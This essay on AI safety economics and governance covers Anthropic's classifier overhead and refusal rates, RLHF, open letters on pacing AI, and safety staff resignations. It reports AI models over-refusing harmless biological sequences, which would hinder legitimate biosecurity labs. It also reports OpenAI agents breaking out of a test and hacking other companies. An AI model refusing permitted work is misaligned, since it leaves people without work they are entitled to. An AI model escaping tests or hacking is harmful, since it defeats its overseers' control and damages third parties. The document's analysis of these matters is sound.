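Anthropic protects some of its Claude models with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers run every time a customer uses the model, so their cost grows with usage.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues wrote in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that an early prototype was effective but refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing. They reported that a cheaper version, which Anthropic built next, raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and the share of ordinary conversations that ended in a refusal by 0.38 percentage points. It cut the share of test attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They described this version as practical to deploy, and Anthropic wrote in its announcement of "only minimal additional cost".

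A year later, Anthropic's own researchers were less generous. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, wrote that these costs had "limited the deployment viability" of the earlier system. They reduced them in stages:

1. They replaced two separate classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together. This worked better but cost about 50% more.
2. They had a small classifier check every conversation and pass only the suspicious ones, about 10%, to a larger one. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4.
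3. They added a very simple classifier that reads the signals the main model produces inside itself as it writes. The main model has to compute these signals anyway, so reading them costs almost nothing. This brought the total reduction to more than 40 times.

By a rough calculation, if the old overhead was 23.7%, the change in the first step would have raised it to about 36%, and dividing by 40 gives 0.9%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4. Some of the difference between 23.7% and 1% may come from the choice of model, because the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model more expensive to run. The new system would refuse about 500 in a million harmless requests (0.05%), while the old one added about 3,800 refusals per million.

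These percentages are easier to judge as money. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI companies' spending, estimates that Anthropic had $4.5 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent $2.7 billion on computing to run its models for customers. It calls its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative because they come from press reports. Suppose none of the $2.7 billion had paid for classifiers, and Anthropic then added them to everything it ran. The gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying for this computing.

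| Extra cost of running the models | Extra spending per year | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 40% |
| 1% | $27 million | 39.4% |
| 5% | $135 million | 37% |
| 23.7% | $640 million | 25.8% |

A compute overhead of 23.7% from the classifiers would have taken more than a third of Anthropic's gross profit, which is not a minimal cost, while an overhead of 1% would have taken less than 2%. The actual cost would have been smaller because Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers on every model.

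The dollar cost of the overhead grows with the company. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to coverage of its share-sale filing in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). If running its models still took 60% of revenue, a 1% overhead would have cost about $98 million in those six months, and the original 23.7% about $2.3 billion. The engineers who cut the overhead therefore saved the company a great deal of money and made the safeguard easier to keep.

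The 1% figure may not apply everywhere. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in early 2026, Amodei said that classifiers made up close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models and reduced its profit margins. He runs the company and has reason to stress its sacrifices, but the higher figure could also reflect cheaper models or older classifiers.

Average refusal rates can also hide the burden on people with legitimate work in dangerous fields, who are likely to lose the most. In an outside test, *BioFirewall* (2026) had three Claude models judge whether biological sequences were hazardous. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the harmless sequences and about 83% of the toxins, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6% and about 76%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost none of the harmless sequences and none of the toxins.

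This test measured the models' behaviour as a whole, so we can't attribute every refusal to the classifiers. Few customers send such material, but a 38% refusal rate would seriously hinder a biosecurity laboratory that depends on this kind of work, whatever the average for other users. Opus 4.8 refused almost as many toxins as Sonnet 5 and made far fewer mistakes, so better engineering can probably reduce this problem too.

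The classifiers became cheap to run only after another year's work, and their low average refusal rate doesn't show how much they hinder scientists in dangerous fields. Running costs fell only because a company was willing to accept the early expense, or at least to keep working on reducing it. A developer that had judged the idea by the first prototype might reasonably have given up.

### Was RLHF's success a case of persuasion?

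RLHF is probably the most widely used technique from the safety community. OpenAI used it for ChatGPT, other developers adopted it or something similar, and DeepSeek included a stage of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness in R1's training. RLHF was very successful at changing how developers train their models.

The method's spread is weaker evidence that anyone had changed their mind about the danger. Builders had a strong commercial reason to use a method that made a small model more attractive than one over a hundred times its size. Ouyang and colleagues argued that alignment was a better investment than a larger model for the tasks OpenAI's customers wanted done, and someone who thought the danger was imaginary could accept that argument. DeepSeek wrote that its harmlessness stage would also refine the model's reasoning, yet outside researchers soon found R1's safeguards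 unsatisfactory. Builders had adopted training that pleases users more reliably than training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

RLHF may also have sped up the race among AI developers. GPT-3 had been available for more than two years before ChatGPT made language models popular with the public, and ChatGPT's success gave rivals a strong reason to hurry. On this view, safety-minded researchers supplied the technique that turned an awkward text predictor into a profitable product.

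Builders had other ways to make models follow instructions. By 2021, researchers had trained models called FLAN and T0 on large collections of ordinary language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues compared their own versions of these with a GPT-3 that had gone through only the first step of RLHF. Contractors preferred the FLAN version to that baseline 30% of the time, the T0 version 27% of the time, and InstructGPT 73% of the time. Without RLHF, a popular chatbot might have arrived later or worked less well. But the first step alone gave a better assistant than either alternative and needed no reward model, so the delay might have been short.

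Safety-minded people did gain from the method's popularity. Developers now had a routine training stage in which they could teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and safety researchers had large models to study. ChatGPT also helped convince Bengio that the danger was close. It is hard to say whether these gains were worth the extra speed, because nobody knows how long a comparable product would otherwise have taken to appear.

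The classifiers are a better test of whether builders will pay for safety, since they cost money and most customers get nothing from them. Amodei says that some other companies use them, but not all, and that nothing obliges any of them to continue. He worries about another prisoner's dilemma, in which companies remove their classifiers to save money. The temptation is small when the overhead is 1%, but it grows when investors are watching margins. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic's filing played down the company's willingness to "pay real costs for safety".

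## What did open letters change?

A company that pays for an expensive safeguard usually can't tell whether its rivals would do the same, but an open letter can give it some idea. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) because it "helps establish common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. Common knowledge is what everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows too. A builder who worries privately about how fast AI is developing can do little alone. If a thousand colleagues and competitors publicly share the worry, a joint slowdown looks more realistic, even if nobody has offered a new argument.

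Safety-minded people have published six main letters and statements since 2015.

| Letter | Request | Signers | Cost to signers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities, January 2015 | More research on making AI reliable and beneficial | AI scientists and safety researchers, including DeepMind's three founders | None | $10 million for research grants |
| Asilomar principles, January 2017 | Follow 23 principles, including cooperation on safety | Several thousand people, including leading builders | None, since nobody enforced the principles | A text that later campaigners could quote |
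| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Over 30,000 people, but no head of a leading developer | None for most, high for any developer that complied | Wide publicity and no pause |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Hinton and Bengio, among others | None | Political attention |
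| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Ban superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Hinton, Bengio and many public figures, but no head of a leading developer | None for most, very high for any developer that complied | No ban |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US support for international tools to pace AI development | 1,324 employees of AI companies by 2 August | Low, since two of the main employers endorsed it | A shared vocabulary for later proposals |

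The heads of the leading AI developers signed only open letters that did not commit them to stop their work.

### The first letters asked for very little

In early January 2015, AI scientists met lawyers and economists at a private conference in Puerto Rico. The organisers were the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on technological threats to humanity, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Jaan Tallinn paid for the conference, according to CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge. The open letter that followed called AI's potential benefits huge and recommended research on how to gain them while avoiding the pitfalls.

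Almost anyone could agree with CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Its first 70 or so signers included Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, alongside research leaders from Google and Microsoft. Thomas Dietterich, who later declined to answer the AI Impacts survey, also signed. The printed version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), lists ten authors, including Dietterich and DeepMind's founders. FLI eventually counted 11,251 signatures.

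The letter's clearest result was funding for research. On 15 January Musk gave $10 million for grants, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, and that summer FLI chose 37 projects to fund. The grants helped academics work on AI safety, but they didn't require any developer to change how it trained or released its models. Musk, who had signed the letter, co-founded OpenAI that December.

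FLI held a second conference in January 2017 at Asilomar in California. Participants agreed on 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them. Hassabis, Sutskever and LeCun signed. One principle was that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but nobody was assigned to check whether they did. In its 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, FLI quoted the principle that people should plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and said that this level of planning "is not happening".

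### Why there was no pause in 2023

FLI published that letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. FLI explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research could continue and that companies could keep selling existing products. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if developers didn't agree quickly.

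Fortune (2023) reported that over 1,100 people had signed within a week, including Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Connor Leahy, the former student who had dropped a plan to copy GPT-2, signed as head of the AI company Conjecture. Bengio, Russell and three DeepMind researchers also signed, according to The Decoder. But only a handful of companies could have trained a model more powerful than GPT-4, and none of their heads signed, so most signers were asking other people to stop.

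FLI also gave developers no way to check on each other, so a company that paused would have had to trust its rivals to do the same, just after ChatGPT's success had shown how much a leading product could be worth. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4.

We can't credit the letter with OpenAI's delay in starting GPT-5. In April Altman said that the company was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but a company that has just finished one large model often takes months to start the next. He also complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and OpenAI was still adding to GPT-4.

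Musk's behaviour damaged the letter's credibility. He had registered a new AI company, X.AI, in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before FLI published the letter. A six-month pause on models stronger than GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI, which he had left on bad terms, but not his own company, which had no model yet. He may still have been sincere, since his fears about AI had also led him to help start OpenAI. But rivals had an obvious reason to distrust a request for restraint from someone preparing to compete with them.

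Amodei (2026) has since argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause would have been a waste even if everyone had agreed to it. He writes that the idea "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers so much that an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the risk.

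Some evidence supports this view. Bai and colleagues had already found that small models could give a misleading picture of how safety training affects large ones. But FLI had proposed that developers and outside experts use the six months to write shared safety rules, with independent audits. They could have started on those rules without a dangerous model to study, and in 2026 Amodei himself signed a letter saying that the world still lacked the tools to slow AI down. He also values pacing because it gives the public more time to decide how to use AI, and that reason applied in 2023 as well. His judgement is more convincing about alignment experiments than about the rest of the work, and he runs a company that a pause would have restrained.

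### Did the letter make the subject discussable?

The letter's defenders argue that it succeeded in another way, by making the dangers of AI an acceptable topic for governments and the press. Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* credits the letter with renewing urgency among governments, but notes that AI companies kept accelerating and invested vast sums in infrastructure.

Their best evidence came two months later, on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told The New York Times that a long list of remedies would have diluted the message. In September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the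 sentence in her annual speech to the European Parliament.

This shows that leading builders were willing to warn publicly of a danger that many sceptics had thought absurd. It is much weaker evidence that the pause letter made them willing. Altman had already given such a warning in 2015, politicians had just seen ChatGPT and GPT-4 for themselves, and Hinton had left Google at the start of May to warn about AI. The pause letter probably made it easier to ask a minister or chief executive about extinction, but it was only one of several causes within a few months.

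The extinction statement also left each signer free to decide what "priority" meant. Altman could sign it and go on building more powerful models, on the grounds that OpenAI was the right company to build them.

In October 2025, FLI made a far more demanding request, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The political coalition was unusually wide, but the statement had the same weakness as the pause letter, because the people who ran the leading developers did not sign.

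In June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to explicitly call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, Axios reported. The company gave its own reason, warning that AI might soon build its successors without meaningful human oversight. Claude was by then writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code.

### What the 2026 letter asked for

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked other companies. The signers said that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control, so society might need "the option to buy time". They said competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody had the means to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support international work on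 the technical methods and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) got this wrong in its headline but quoted the request accurately in the article. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stressed on the first day that the request was not a call to stop. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause".

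Some signatories wanted more than the text asked for. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misaligned models at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Leo Gao, also at OpenAI, wrote that survival depended on slowing the race. Their colleague Vie McCoy opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. All four could sign because the text committed them only to preparing.

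They mainly lacked a way to check that rivals had slowed down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz cites MIRI research that found an outsider can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly if the developer reports enough information. An inspector might then rerun a sample of the work done on a company's chips and check that it matched what the company had declared. This would not cover chips that a company or government never declared.

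### Who signed it, and who didn't?

The letter had 1,134 signatures by the evening of its launch. Of these, 267, nearly a quarter, were anonymous, according to a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures the next day, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives 1,324 by 2 August.

Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduces, compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn.

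| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough because LinkedIn data depends on what people put in their profiles, and many employees may not have heard of the letter before the count. The Google figure is especially doubtful. Google has far more than 10,219 employees, so that number must cover only part of the company, but the signers included people outside DeepMind, such as a security officer in Google's cloud business. Even at Anthropic, about nine in ten employees had not signed, though that doesn't mean they disagreed.

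Support was stronger among senior researchers. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan, also signed. Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed too, and Sutskever, who now runs his own company, did so within days. Altman and Hassabis were not among the prominent names at the launch.

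Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. Anthropic said its research on AI building AI showed the need for pacing tools. OpenAI said that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would have to slow it down, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman told reporters that OpenAI's researchers had helped shape the text. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that he wanted the government rather than any company to hold the tools and decide when to use them. Meta declined to comment to CNN.

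Most signers at Anthropic and OpenAI had little to fear because they had their employers' approval. Some people still signed anonymously, which suggests that they expected trouble, perhaps from colleagues or a future employer.

Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was the one company Mowshowitz called conspicuously missing. Musk had supported a pause in 2023, before his company had large models of its own. Once it had them, almost none of its staff publicly supported even preparing for a pause.

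### Was the wording too weak?

Nate Soares of MIRI called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" and was glad it existed, but thought it badly understated the danger. He went through it clause by clause, and Mowshowitz replied to most of his points.

Soares objected first to the opening, in which the signers say AI could bring a dramatically better future but this is "not guaranteed". He thought the real disagreement among experts was whether AI had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed in that way about its risk of collapse. Mowshowitz also wanted a stronger opening.

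They disagreed more about the phrase "emerging risks". Soares suspected that ordinary readers would think of models escaping from test environments, while some signers meant machines that might replace humanity. He also thought it was misleading to offer "security measures" and "oversight" as remedies, because neither would hold back a superintelligent machine that could improve itself. He wanted the signers to say that society might need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

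Mowshowitz preferred that sentence on its merits. But he thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures, and that the organisers had said about as much as they could without losing too many. They had deliberately left the risks vague so that people with different fears could support the same practical step. They had also replaced "pause" with "pace", and mentioned existing work on monitoring new models so that the White House could treat the request as an extension of its own policy. He agreed that security and oversight would not be enough, but thought they would still help.

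Nobody offered a stronger text to the same people, so we can't know how many would have refused. Leading builders had avoided both earlier letters that would have required them to stop, which supports Mowshowitz. But his defence also limits what we can learn from the signatures. If the organisers chose words that people could interpret differently, the total shows only how many people supported the mildest interpretation. A government official could not learn from it how many of the 1,324 signatories feared extinction, or how many would accept a slowdown next year.

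### Regulatory capture and China

Other critics thought the signers naive or distrusted their motives. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) collected many of these reactions. Adam Thierer, a long-standing opponent of AI regulation, called it outrageous that the two leading American laboratories wanted global limits on the whole sector. The suspicion is that they wanted regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported a related charge from experts who spoke to the Associated Press in September. They thought the two companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

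The charge of regulatory capture is more plausible as a warning about future rules than as an explanation of why more than a thousand employees signed the letter. A limit on the most advanced models would restrict Anthropic and OpenAI first and give weaker rivals time to catch up, so it would be an odd way for the two companies to protect their lead. But the letter left every detail open, and if officials later turned pacing into expensive tests or licences, large companies could afford them more easily than small ones. OpenAI was already discussing pacing tools with the White House.

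The objection about China is harder to answer. The economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" In June David Sacks, the White House's former "AI czar", had put America's lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). If he was right, a six-month halt, the length FLI proposed in 2023, could use up most or all of that lead if only American companies took part.

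The signers had asked for an international effort for this reason, and Ball thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with. But the day before the letter appeared, China's commerce ministry had accused the United States of "AI hegemonism". The AI Daily Brief argued that the signers knew no plan could work without China and should have said so.

mtslive, in *America First*, questions whether the United States needs China's agreement at all. If only American companies can produce a frontier model, they could slow down without being overtaken. But according to Axios, the Chinese model Kimi K3 had reached the frontier that same July, and anyone could download it. If so, the United States would have little time to spare if it slowed down alone.

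### What followed, and the demand to "just stop"

The letter quickly changed how people talked about slowing AI. In September, Amodei used its phrase in the title of his essay and linked to the letter when he set out his own plan. The same month, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that the two governments discuss the subject. The letter can't have caused OpenAI's pause in training, since Altman said that the hacking incident had forced it. Washington probably hadn't provided what the signers wanted, since the companies asked again. On 2 December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day.

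Many critics asked why the signers didn't simply stop. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, mocked them for begging the government to halt work they were doing themselves. McCoy answered that the signers wanted the government to do something the laboratories could not do alone. Geoff Penington of OpenAI also mentioned that competitors that agree to hold back may break antitrust law. But neither point explains why the senior signers offered so little themselves. The AI Daily Brief argued that people of their standing could have proposed a date, draft criteria for a slowdown or a coalition of companies. Schulman, too, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

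One reader of Mowshowitz's post thought that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, citing OpenAI as an example. In November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought back Altman, and he returned within days. The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" did not threaten to leave, and they addressed their request to a government that did not depend on their work.

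## What did resignations and public warnings by insiders change?

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" kept their jobs, but other safety-minded staff had resigned over the years. Employees who stay can see unreleased models and argue with the people who make the decisions, but they usually can't criticise the company in public. Resigning lets them speak out, but they learn nothing new about the company's models, and confidentiality agreements still cover much of what they already know. Leaving can also be expensive, because AI companies pay their staff partly in shares that employees earn over several years.

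### The board's failed attempt to remove Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to the non-profit that controlled the company, so its duty was to OpenAI's mission, not to investors. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. Most of the staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Pressure from employees and investors led to Altman's return after five days (Fortune, 2025). Sutskever wrote that he "deeply regretted" his part, and he and several other directors left the board.

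The evidence is mixed on whether the OpenAI board removed Altman over safety, as people often say. Emmett Shear, who replaced him for a few days, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. The staff also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The crisis does show that a board with the legal power to remove a chief executive could not use it against the wishes of his employees and investors.

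The attempt to remove Altman left safety-minded people with less power. Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 New Yorker investigation, reports that Altman's allies filled the board and that an independent inquiry into the allegations against him never produced a written report.

### What happened to the promise of 20%

OpenAI had set up its Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems far smarter than people. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

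*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to the promised 20%. Executives repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, including spare capacity between quarterly budgets. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

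The wording of the promise gave OpenAI a lot of discretion. "To date" limited it to the computing that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. Nobody told the team how OpenAI would spread the computing over the four years. An even split would have meant 5% a year. If the New Yorker's figure uses the same base, the team got between a fifth and two-fifths of that. One of Kahn's sources noted that OpenAI could also have given the team 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. OpenAI closed the team after ten months, before anyone could see whether it would do so.

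Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then moved the team's remaining 25 or so members to other work. In his last post, Leike told OpenAI's employees that he was counting on them to change its culture (Goldman, 2024).

Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and promised to improve OpenAI's safety work, but they described a different kind of work, with much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theories about controlling future ones. On 28 May OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee of the board. Altman was a member, which Fortune (2024) noted looked awkward after Leike's criticism. He left that September, when OpenAI made the committee independent of management. This was a real change in oversight, but OpenAI did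 not restore the team or its chips.

### Kokotajlo and the exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, quit in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

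His refusal mattered because it left him free to discuss the terms, which people who had signed could not do. Vox published them on 17 May, the day of Leike's public criticism. Altman replied the next day. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his post, in which he said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' shares. Altman may not have read everything he signed, but OpenAI had used the threat to take back equity. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI said it would not cancel vested equity and released former staff from their promises not to criticise it, except where it had made the same promise in return.

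No other resignation has had such a clear result. OpenAI changed a specific practice within days of an objection that its chief executive publicly accepted. Fear of lawsuits or of losing recruits may have contributed, but OpenAI had been content to keep the clause until somebody exposed it. OpenAI gave up little except the ability to prevent some criticism. The change was also narrow. Former staff still had to keep secrets, outsiders could not check that everyone had received the notice, and OpenAI trained and released its models as before.

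### "A Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others tried to extend this success to the whole industry with *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). They argued that AI companies knew a lot about their systems' risks but had only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public. Employees could disclose these risks, they argued, but ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks did not involve breaking the law.

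Eleven of the letter's 13 signers were current or former OpenAI staff. The four who still worked there signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter.

| Request to AI companies | What followed |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no loss of earned shares for making it | OpenAI had already dropped most such terms. In July 2024 Anthropic said it would not enforce its own against people with safety concerns. |
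| An anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body | California now requires large developers to run an anonymous internal process. It does not require an independent body. |
| A culture of open criticism, as long as trade secrets stay protected | No law requires one, and OpenAI's staff were still arguing about it in late 2026. |
| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | California protects some reports to managers and public authorities, but not to the press. |

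The Californian law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone with responsibility inside the company, and they don't have to show that the danger is illegal. This answers one of the signers' main complaints. But the clause covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not be protected. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing the group. The letter's influence on the law is hard to isolate because California's legislature had already passed whistleblower protections in a 2024 bill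 that the governor vetoed.

Some journalists thought the signers' own warnings lacked detail. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the accompanying New York Times article, that Microsoft was thought to have released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this but later admitted testing an early version of the model before a joint safety board had reviewed it. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. Such agreements are a serious handicap for anyone who leaves to warn the public, because they restrict the details that would persuade people.

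### Later departures and what followed

More of OpenAI's safety staff left over the following months. Miles Brundage, whose team advised on how the company and society should prepare for more capable AI, resigned in October 2024 (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). He said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that he was leaving partly because of limits on what he could publish. Steven Adler, who announced his exit in January 2025, called the race to build AGI a very risky gamble.

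Former staff had more success when they acted together and addressed someone with power over the company. In April 2025, 12 of them asked to submit a brief in Musk's lawsuit, arguing that OpenAI was abandoning its non-profit mission. Less than two weeks later, several of them, including Adler and Kokotajlo, signed a letter opposing OpenAI's plan to restructure, as Fortune reported. In May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control after all. The former employees had helped make the case against the plan, but OpenAI credited discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have blocked it.

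Two researchers resigned in February 2026, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and neither company announced a change of course in response. Mrinank Sharma, the lead author of Anthropic's first paper on its classifiers, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" and planned to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, left over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Hitzig feared the company would break its promises to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers.

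Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September 2026 reached a far larger audience. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". He accused OpenAI's staff of not grasping the stakes, and wrote that Anthropic's staff did but felt they had to win the race because no rival would be as responsible. According to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

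Two of Coxon's former colleagues publicly supported him and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at over 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) thought this support set Coxon's case apart from earlier resignations. The support also shows that employees can sometimes speak out without resigning, at least where their employer already says much the same thing.

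*Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention after Coxon's post, which grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Coxon probably gave the executives a larger audience for something they had already decided to say. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their training before he resigned, and that Anthropic had already promised to explain its plans for pacing "in the coming weeks".

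David Robinson left OpenAI within the next month. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and wanted AI companies to work as rigorously as nuclear power stations. In an essay for The Atlantic, he criticised OpenAI's habit of releasing products, then looking for problems and fixing them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and reports his view that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to improve its safety measures.

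### What happened to people who argued from inside

Staying to raise concerns internally has a poor record too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, sent OpenAI's board a memo after a security incident, warning that the company was not protecting its models from espionage. By his account, reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he received an official warning for sending it. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed him and another safety researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

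In 2026 two other employees told OpenAI's executives by email that nobody was properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so the models could come out on time, according to the New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The two employees said OpenAI added no further controls, according to a Chinese summary by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. Months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face.

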